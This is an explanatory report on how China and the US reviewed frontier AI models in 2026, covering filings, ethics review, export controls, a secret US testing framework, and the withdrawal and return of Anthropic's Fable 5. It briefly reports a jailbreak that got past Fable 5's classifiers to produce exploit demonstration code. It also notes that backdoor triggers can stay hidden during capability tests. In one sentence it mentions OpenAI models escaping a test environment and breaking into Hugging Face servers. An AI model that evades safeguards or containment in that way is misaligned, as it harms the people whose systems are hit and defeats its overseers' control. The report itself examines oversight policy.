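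The same rules encourage "sandbox" platforms, and Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute urged providers to use them for development and testing. Guo's report does not mention suspending any rules for companies in these sandboxes, though regulators in other fields sometimes do so. The platforms therefore seem to help providers prepare for review rather than avoid it.

### The ethics review of 2026

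Research became partly subject to review in 2026. On 20 March, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments adopted trial rules on AI ethics, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop AI must set up ethics committees to review projects for fairness, controllability, privacy and other concerns. The draft rules also let them outsource the committee, according to the introduction to *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

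The review procedure depends on the risk. CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* lists general, simplified, expert and emergency procedures. Developers need an expert review, which the authorities organise, for research on models that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, and for highly autonomous decision-making systems. The expert review requirement probably covers most work on large chatbots, which the 2023 measures did not cover until launch.

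An activity that already has regulatory approval in a relevant area can skip the expert review, so that developers don't have to prove the same thing twice. Because the exemption depends on the activity's approval rather than the developer's record, a company with a poor history can use it for any project that another regulator has cleared, and a spotless history does not extend it to a new, unapproved project.

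It is less clear what counts as approval. A CAC filing might count, but developers normally file a model when it is nearly ready for the public, whereas the ethics review concerns research and development. A filing for last year's chatbot would help with next year's only if officials regarded the two as the same activity. The exemption seems to remove only the expert stage, so a developer would presumably still need its own committee's approval.

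In May the ministry launched a pilot programme in provinces and cities that already host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Xinhua describes the programme as a way to work out how the new reviews should operate in practice. It does not describe it as an experiment in waiving reviews, though a local pilot would be a natural place to try a shorter procedure for reliable developers.

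### No exemption for a good record

None of the relief in force under these schemes is an exemption for trusted developers. Internal tools need no filing because the public cannot use them, apps can register instead of filing because they call a model that has already been filed, and the ethics exemption depends on an earlier approval. The idea of reserving full review for high-risk models would also have based relief on the model rather than the developer. The Cyberspace Administration of China mentions no fast track or white list of companies in its notice.

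The CAC's lists also suggest that reputation and political standing do not excuse a company from review. Baidu and Huawei, which would be obvious candidates for such an exemption, have both gone through it. So has Apple, which had to register again for new devices.

The lists cannot rule out informal favours. Bit Wise's sources said the procedure was poorly formalised and kept changing, so two companies could have quite different experiences. An official who has dealt with a company three times may well ask it fewer questions the fourth time. In practice, the company would then be getting a lighter review for its good record, but no rule would entitle it to one, and a competitor would have no way to find out.

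### Tighter control in 2026

At a meeting under Premier Li Qiang on 29 June 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for better rules on AI ethics, testing and certification, and for a "tiered and classified" system of safety supervision, according to Wei (2026), in *国务院常务会议解读｜国务院常务会议部署人工智能发展有关工作*. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concluded that Beijing was "getting ready to gate model releases".

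China already does that for public chatbots, so the change would have to widen coverage or add tests of something other than content. The official summary in National Business Daily's *李强主持召开国务院常务会议* (2026) does not announce a new test or a date. The same paragraph calls for very large computing clusters and faster commercial use of AI. "Tiered" supervision could also mean less work for low-risk products, which the lawyer had described two years earlier.

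A research centre under the industry ministry took a more concrete step in July, when it began to build a safety benchmark. Chen reported that the benchmark will score content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and that the centre invited companies to help build it. Its stated purpose is to support compliance, but the centre has not made it a condition of release. If the CAC came to accept the benchmark's results in a filing, developers might no longer have to write their own test questions, though they would face harder ones.

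Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher, argues that Beijing could extend the existing filing to cover dangerous capabilities without a new legal basis. Developers would have to disclose what a model can do in a cyberattack and how far it can act on its own. Officials would examine retrained models more closely and could attach conditions on who gets access. This forecast is credible because the CAC introduced its chatbot tests in much the same way.

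The government has gone furthest with exports. In July the Ministry of Commerce was consulting AI and chip companies about new limits, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts, according to the announcement reproduced in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). The ministries took comments until 15 November, but one requirement applied immediately. Until the revised list takes effect, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it sells a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use there. This registration is separate from the CAC's registration of apps.

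For large models, the thresholds are more than 10²⁶ operations of training, more than 2 trillion parameters (weights), or capability among the top ten in the world. These figures come from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, as reported by Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. The account added that the draft would ban exports of large models trained on what the state classes as "core data". But the draft also contains a good deal of relief, which the commerce ministry's spokesperson explained to Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*:

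| How the technology leaves China | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Users abroad reach a restricted model through an API, app or website | Not a technology export |
| The technology is already public, through open source or a research paper | Outside the controls |
| A company releases a restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| A company runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
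| A company installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Export licence |

All of this relief depends on which technology is exported and how, not on who exports it. The ministry also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so the destination matters too.

On 22 October the CCTV-affiliated account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had completed the export registration and obtained the right to release their models openly and license them abroad. Stan noted that neither company had immediately answered Reuters' questions. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) pointed out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek, so the clearance concerned the transfer of the technology, not access to the service.

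Under the draft, any open-source release of AI technology gets an automatic licence, whoever makes it, so this is not special treatment for two favoured companies. They got through in six days, and their fame may have helped. The ministries ask exporters for the recipient, destination, use and expected price, and their announcement does not mention a decision to approve or refuse. According to the account, however, companies "obtain" rights by registering. If that is right, the commerce ministry may be turning a registration into a permit, as the CAC did with its filing.

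### Does Beijing loosen when it feels behind?

Singer and Sheehan argue in their Carnegie Endowment paper that these changes follow a cycle in which China's leaders loosen control when they feel technologically weak, because they need growth, and tighten it when they feel strong. They divide the record into four periods: light regulation from 2017 to early 2020, a crackdown until late 2022, a period of catching up until early 2025, and a "crossroads" since DeepSeek released its R1 model. The economy also matters, since a government can more safely burden its companies when growth is healthy.

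The thesis explains the retreat of 2023 well. ChatGPT had just shown that Chinese developers were behind, the economy had grown by only 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, a month before the final rules. MERICS gave a similar explanation at the time. The export draft also fits the thesis, because governments seldom restrict exports of technology they consider second-rate, and a threshold of the global top ten applies only to models that can compete with the best.

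The filing process fits less well with the idea that China loosens its rules to catch up and tightens them when it is confident. Officials began testing models directly in 2023 and 2024, when China was supposedly loosening its rules. The written requirements were milder than those in the April draft, but the review of public chatbots was stricter than anything the CAC had applied to recommendation algorithms during the crackdown. China has also continued to ease its rules since its confidence returned, with a shorter list of requirements in the 2025 standard, hundreds of new registrations and automatic licences for open-source exports.

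Another possible reason for the tightening of 2026, besides confidence, is that Chinese leaders were alarmed by what the newest models could do. The State Council met in the same month that Washington restricted two American models over their cyber capabilities, and the first reason the commerce ministry gave for its draft was the danger of hostile actors using AI-written malware. Hogue-Spears wrote that summer that no Chinese laboratory had yet released a model in the same class as the American ones, so it is not clear that Beijing felt confident.

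Singer and Sheehan also acknowledge that technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together until 2025, so the earlier periods cannot show which of them drove policy. The two have since diverged, with Chinese models reaching the frontier while venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in a year. The thesis gives no firm basis for predicting policy in such a period, and almost any mixture of loosening and tightening would be consistent with it.

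They also offer an explanation for the easing that does not depend on the cycle. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Taiwan does less political damage than a post that millions of people share. On that view, officials relaxed a little because they had learned that chatbots threatened them less than social media did.

The government's decisions seem to depend more on what it is regulating than on how strong it feels. It has eased review for factories, hospitals and apps built on tested models, and has kept or added controls on services that reach a mass audience and on advanced technology that might leave the country. It eased the rules for industry in 2023, when it felt behind, and kept them light after R1, when it felt more confident. Singer and Sheehan's cycle implies that political tests for public chatbots would ease if Chinese developers fell behind again,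 but the CAC introduced those tests the last time China was behind.

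## The US framework of 2026: early government access to new models

The US government first got regular access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department unit now called CAISI test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the developer of Grok, made similar agreements in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and cannot ban products.

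### What CAISI tests

The 2024 agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not cover every frontier company. The May 2026 agreements extended the coverage, and CAISI renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to match the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

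CAISI tests models for capabilities that matter to national security. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This makes the tests much more informative, because a model trained to refuse will not write an attack program even if it could write a good one, and a user who later gets past the safeguards can use that ability. China's question banks, by contrast, mostly check the answers and refusals that an ordinary user would see.

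Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists in AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, so officials can use questions they would not want to make public.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's announcement gives that number but does not name the models or describe the results. It mentions "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the agreements, but an outsider cannot tell which models improved or whether a bad result ever delayed a release.

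CAISI has published more about foreign models. A June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) credits it with publicly comparing leading Chinese and American models and researching serious security vulnerabilities. The letter also cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that the White House had reined in the unit as national security concerns grew. A week before the report, the president had given an intelligence agency the most important decision about the new review.

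### The text of the order

The Center for American Progress traces Executive Order 14409 to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its model Mythos had unusually strong hacking abilities. In May, President Trump abandoned a draft that would have given the government 90 days of early access to new models. The version he signed on 2 June reduced this to 30 days, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported.

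Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to set up the review. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role.

The officials first had to develop the classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. The law firm Ropes & Gray stresses in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the choice went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The order's wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models meet it. Read literally, "such a determination" refers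 to the threshold, while developers ask "the Federal Government" whether their model meets it. Since the threshold is secret, whoever sets it probably also has to apply it.

The officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" to get early access. The order's stated reasons for including the partners are secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure.

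The 30-day limit applies only to the period before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". The order sets no limit on the partner stage, so the public may have to wait several more weeks. It also doesn't specify what happens after the 30 days if the testers have found something alarming. It sets no pass mark and doesn't require the developer to repair the model.

Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Under a standard clause at the end, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer could not use it to hold officials to the 30 days.

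The order does not mention training data, which Chinese developers must sample and document. This omission matters less for tests of hacking skill, which testers can measure directly, than for backdoors, because a hidden trigger may stay inactive throughout a capability test. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may still face more probing questions about training data, model design and red-team results.

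The order also sets no test for help with biological or chemical weapons. A model that is excellent at designing pathogens could still fall below the threshold if it were mediocre at hacking. CAISI's separate agreements are broad enough to cover such a model, but they apply only to companies that have signed one.

The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary review could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems would create a target for attackers. The order provides no new funding beyond existing budgets.

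The government wants to use these models as well as test them. Three days after the order, Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The NSA therefore has an interest in getting powerful models quickly, which might make it more impatient to finish testing than a body that had no use for them.

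### Seven unpublished pages

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the unpublished framework is a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, a day before the order's deadline.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. On 4 August officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). But a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). A White House official said that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the first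 three. A month later, however, Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported that officials were generally leaving smaller and open-source companies out of the conversation.

People briefed on the August meetings described the contents to Axios, and their account goes beyond the order in several places:

| Question | Text of the order | Framework, as Axios' sources describe it |
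|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| What about open models? | No mention | Excluded, with no restriction on them after release |
| When does the developer submit a model? | While the model is under development | As close to public release as possible |
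| Who carries out the review? | The "Federal Government", after the NSA's determination | Officials from several offices, with no single agency in charge |
| How does the government protect the model? | Confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property terms | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Organisations that the developer and the government select together | Unclear |

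The sources said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The first term is also relative, so a model that is state-of-the-art in January may not be by December. A second company that reaches the same level in December might then escape review, although its model can do just as much damage. A fixed threshold of cyber capability, which the order seems to envisage, would cover both models.

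Nolan takes the limits on employees to mean that a company's staff could not freely use its new model during the review. That would change current practice, because laboratories use their models internally well before they sell them. However, the order mentions insider risk in connection with the government's access, so the limits might instead apply to federal employees, and the question can't be settled without the document.

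Officials asked for models that are nearly ready for launch. Tests of an earlier version might not apply to the product that people eventually use. But a late review delays a product that the company could otherwise sell, and it happens after the model has spent months inside the laboratory. That is too late to prevent incidents during internal testing, such as the one in July 2026 when OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

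In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Press reports partly answer the first two questions but not the third. Axios could not establish whether a foreign government might qualify as a trusted partner. The answer matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. If the American review is exclusive, British testers would have to wait up to a month for a new model and might not get it before the public does.

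### The lawsuit over the documents

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the executive branch has built a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The lawsuit forced the government to describe what it was withholding.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which answered for all four, reported finding 30 relevant records totaling 60 pages and refused to release any of them. It refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny, which read the letter and the list of records, found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

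Besides the framework, the list contains 28 emails and letters to AI laboratories. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, these identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". If that wording is accurate, the government approves early users. OpenAI's word "shared" had suggested, in the case of GPT-5.6, that the government was only told about them. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the rules for doing so.

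The government withheld the partners' names partly because they come from confidential customer lists that it had received for national security purposes. It withheld the framework itself partly under a national security exemption, which protects only properly classified information. Yet in August a White House official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. Either officials classified the framework after that, or they consider some part of it classified.

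The remaining record is a draft executive order dated 24 May. It includes a discussion of legal authority with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. When Protect Democracy asked for the framework's legal basis, the government pointed to this draft but withheld it too. Government lawyers evidently considered the question, but the public does not know what they concluded.

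### A head start for defenders

The main argument for early access is that a model that finds software flaws helps whoever gets it first. If a bank's engineers get the model a few weeks before criminals do, they can look for weak points in the bank's systems and repair them. In line with this argument, the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate. The order also created a clearinghouse to collect reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE.

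The value of the head start depends on what the defenders do with it. In a month, a large bank may repair its most serious flaws, while a rural hospital with no security staff may not even have installed the patches others have written. The value also depends on which partners the government chooses. A flaw in widely used software affects thousands of organisations, so giving the model to the company that maintains the software may protect more people than giving it to a few hospitals.

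The exclusion of open models weakens the argument further. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published, so defenders need time to prepare even more than they do before a closed release. Nolan observes that the exclusion covers the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that come close to the American frontier. Excluding these makes little practical difference, because Chinese companies would be very unlikely to volunteer their models to the NSA. The exclusion matters more if an American company publishes the weights of a model that would otherwise count as covered.

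Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank generally wary of regulation, called the order "a step in the right direction", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, but worried that it was vague about how models would be chosen.

### Who gains from the secrecy

The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. Developers could train their models to score just below a published threshold, and hackers could learn from the tasks what officials fear most. Protect Democracy asks for the text of the framework, the terms for taking part, the names of the partners and the criteria for choosing them, but not for the benchmark. The names are the most sensitive item because a list of partners would show thieves which organisations hold a powerful unreleased model, a risk that does not apply to the criteria.

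In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked Trump to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories accept in their letter that the government may need to withhold parts of it. They argue that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and may entrench the leading companies' models.

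The disadvantage is clearest in planning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google know the terms and can schedule their launches around a month of review. A smaller company whose next model might reach the frontier doesn't know whether to expect a review, what security it would need, or whether its customers could qualify as partners. It may have to explain that uncertainty to investors.

On the other hand, the delay itself affects the leading companies. Companies with less advanced systems and developers of open models probably stay outside the framework, and rivals can use the extra weeks to catch up. Nolan reports that open developers may benefit from facing fewer obstacles, but that customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Some companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

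So far this is a fear, and Nolan reports no lost contracts. A secret review is a weak selling point because customers cannot see the results, but developers can still advertise that it took place. In July Google announced that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. If buyers in banking or defence start to demand such a statement, developers who cannot get a review will have a real grievance.

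The secrecy also affects safety research. Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed accounts of it. Protect Democracy complains that none of them can know whether the government tests for the same kind of failure, or whether its requirements conflict with the fixes the researchers recommend.

The US government has published an executive order, but not the framework that implements it or a list of the models it has reviewed. China is more open on this point, as it publishes its testing standard and a list of filed services.

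### A permit without a statute

The administration could not lawfully have required a permit without a statute, as Just Security's analysis pointed out. One obstacle is the "major questions" doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political importance. The release of frontier models would probably count as such a matter.

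A voluntary framework avoids this problem because, at least formally, nobody has to take part. But it also skips the procedures that normally come with regulation, such as a published draft and a comment period. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion. A developer that disliked the framework would struggle to challenge it in court, because the government could reply that it had only made a request.

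The export controls on Anthropic's two models put pressure on developers to comply with the request. The Center for American Progress regards the controls as an implicit threat to every other developer. The neutral Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the episode may affect companies' willingness to comply.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and GOLD EAGLE seems to depend on that protection. The act does not authorise anyone to review models, but the government has cited it as a reason to withhold the framework.

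The critics disagree about the remedy. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute fears a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything under President Biden. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to have a civilian agency take over. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to overrule the decision. A statute could not settle everything either. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models.

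The administration replies that critics misdescribe the programme. When Trump signed the order, the White House wrote that the order let laboratories share models voluntarily to secure critical infrastructure and strengthen the government's own defences. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it added, because that would chill free speech and innovation. This is a fair answer about coverage, as most new models fall well short of the frontier. However, it does not address the few companies the framework covers, which have to guess what would happen if they declined to share their models.

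### Does a good record earn a lighter review?

The order does not exempt developers with good safety records, or mention developers' records at all. The reported framework exempts open models and, probably, less advanced ones. Both exemptions depend on the model rather than the developer, so a company with a long history of accidents would avoid review if it published its model's weights.

The government is withholding the seven-page framework, so the public cannot know whether it contains an exemption for trusted developers. It could, for example, shorten the review for companies that have a CAISI agreement or have been through the review before. The people who described the document to reporters mentioned no such provision, but they gave only an outline.

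Officials could also favour a developer without any written rule. Under the "up to 30 days" limit, they could let one company proceed after five days and keep another waiting for the full month. They could also treat a company worse because of who it is. The Center for American Progress points out that the Defense Department has tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a contract dispute, and argues that this history leaves little reason to trust the government's discretion.

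To detect either kind of treatment, an outsider would need to know when each developer submitted its model, when the government finished its review, and how capable the model was. Capability matters because a short review of a weak model is not evidence of favour. The government has published none of this information, and a developer whose review was quick has little reason to reveal it.

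## Two US releases held back: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Two launches in the summer of 2026 are publicly documented well enough to reconstruct how the US government treated new models in practice. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market three days after their launch, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 for 13 days at the government's request. Both cases began before officials had finished the voluntary framework.

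### Anthropic's launch and the call from Amazon

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers redirected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacked the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software.

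Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, though the British institute made progress towards one in a brief first round. Anthropic said at the launch that it probably could not rule out such jailbreaks completely and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive.

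Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June to warn that people could jailbreak the new models. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Cai and Haslett's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (2026). A White House official said officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw anything, which Bessent called a "bad decision".

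Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the deployment of Fable 5. An administration official told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both statements could be true, because Anthropic had said publicly that it expected some jailbreaks.

### The order of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, in the US or abroad, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it announced that evening in its *Statement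 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the order fits poorly with the law behind it. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Lutnick also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

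Using a chatbot may not count as an export. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the answer crosses the border, but the weights typically stay on American servers, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export, but the bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The bureau has also classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

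The government would probably reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review questions this argument because the same rules exempt compiled software from such control, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code. The Trump administration might have had a firmer basis in a Biden-era rule that would have created an export category for model weights, but it rescinded that rule in May 2025.

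The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that the law protects "informational materials" from such controls. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### What the government told the public

The public first learned of the order from Anthropic and the press. Until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, the government's case came mainly from anonymous officials. One told Axios that the jailbreak had raised national security risks and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Another blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

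Each of these reasons would imply a different condition for lifting the order. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak and try to repair its relations with officials, but it could not secure the government's computers. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June what the criteria were, who would decide, and whether the department had followed the notice procedure in the statute it cited.

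Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a fuller account under his own name in July, after the models had returned. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether the bureau had done this analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI, the testing unit elsewhere in the Commerce Department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that an "is informed" letter did not need such a review.

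### What changed before the models came back

Talks on Monday 15 June ended without an agreement because officials still believed users could disable some of the guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*. Over the two weeks after the order, Anthropic examined Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and it gave the results in its account of the episode, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

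Amazon's method had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers block as a precaution.

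These results weaken the case that Amazon's finding made Fable 5 unusually dangerous, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and stood to benefit from this result. Its first statement, on 12 June, mentioned minor vulnerabilities but not the code that showed how to exploit one. The tests also cover only what Amazon managed to extract. Officials may have feared that someone else could extract more with the same method, and comparing Fable 5 with weaker models on these few tasks cannot rule that out.

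Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests in ordinary programming. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, it is harder to see how its evaluation could have justified the order, as Kessler's testimony implied it did. CAISI may have reached its view only after 12 June, or the decision may have relied more on the National Security Agency.

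The models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for future releases. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Lutnick publicly confirmed the decision.

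Anthropic also made broader promises. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and lend the testers technical staff and computing power. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share its fixes for independent testing.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the draft, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could learn it. A shared scale could make the next dispute easier to resolve, because in June the two sides had not agreed how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model.

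### OpenAI waits at the government's request

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities. They asked the company to start with a small group but did not order it to. The Information first reported the story on Thursday 25 June. When the preview opened on Friday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, and wrote that the company had planned an open launch.

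The government used no legal power to compel OpenAI. Its concern, as far as the public knows, was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of that skill, while producing about a third as much text. Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had alarmed Washington in April. Nobody reported a particular flaw in GPT-5.6 Sol comparable to the one Amazon found in Fable 5.

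OpenAI used the wait to continue testing. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), it planned two more weeks of attacks by human experts. It also wanted to learn whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. When a classifier flags possible misuse in a high-risk case, the system can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and OpenAI expected this to delay or block some harmless requests. The preview announcement did not specify any fix the government required or any result that would end the wait.

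By 8 July OpenAI had announced a public launch for Thursday 9 July, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). The model became available that day in ChatGPT, in OpenAI's programming tool Codex and through its API, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026). OpenAI had told the public about the request from the start, but Commerce did not do this with its order to Anthropic. Neither OpenAI, in its preview announcement, nor the government gave the public a standard for judging whether 13 days was too long or too short.

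### How a trusted-partner release works

In a trusted-partner release, selected organisations get a model while everyone else waits. The idea is older than the government's involvement. Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar group for its cyber model, called Daybreak. In June the government began to influence the choice, and the access to each model changed as follows:

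| Dates in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Glasswing partners | Everyone | Not released |
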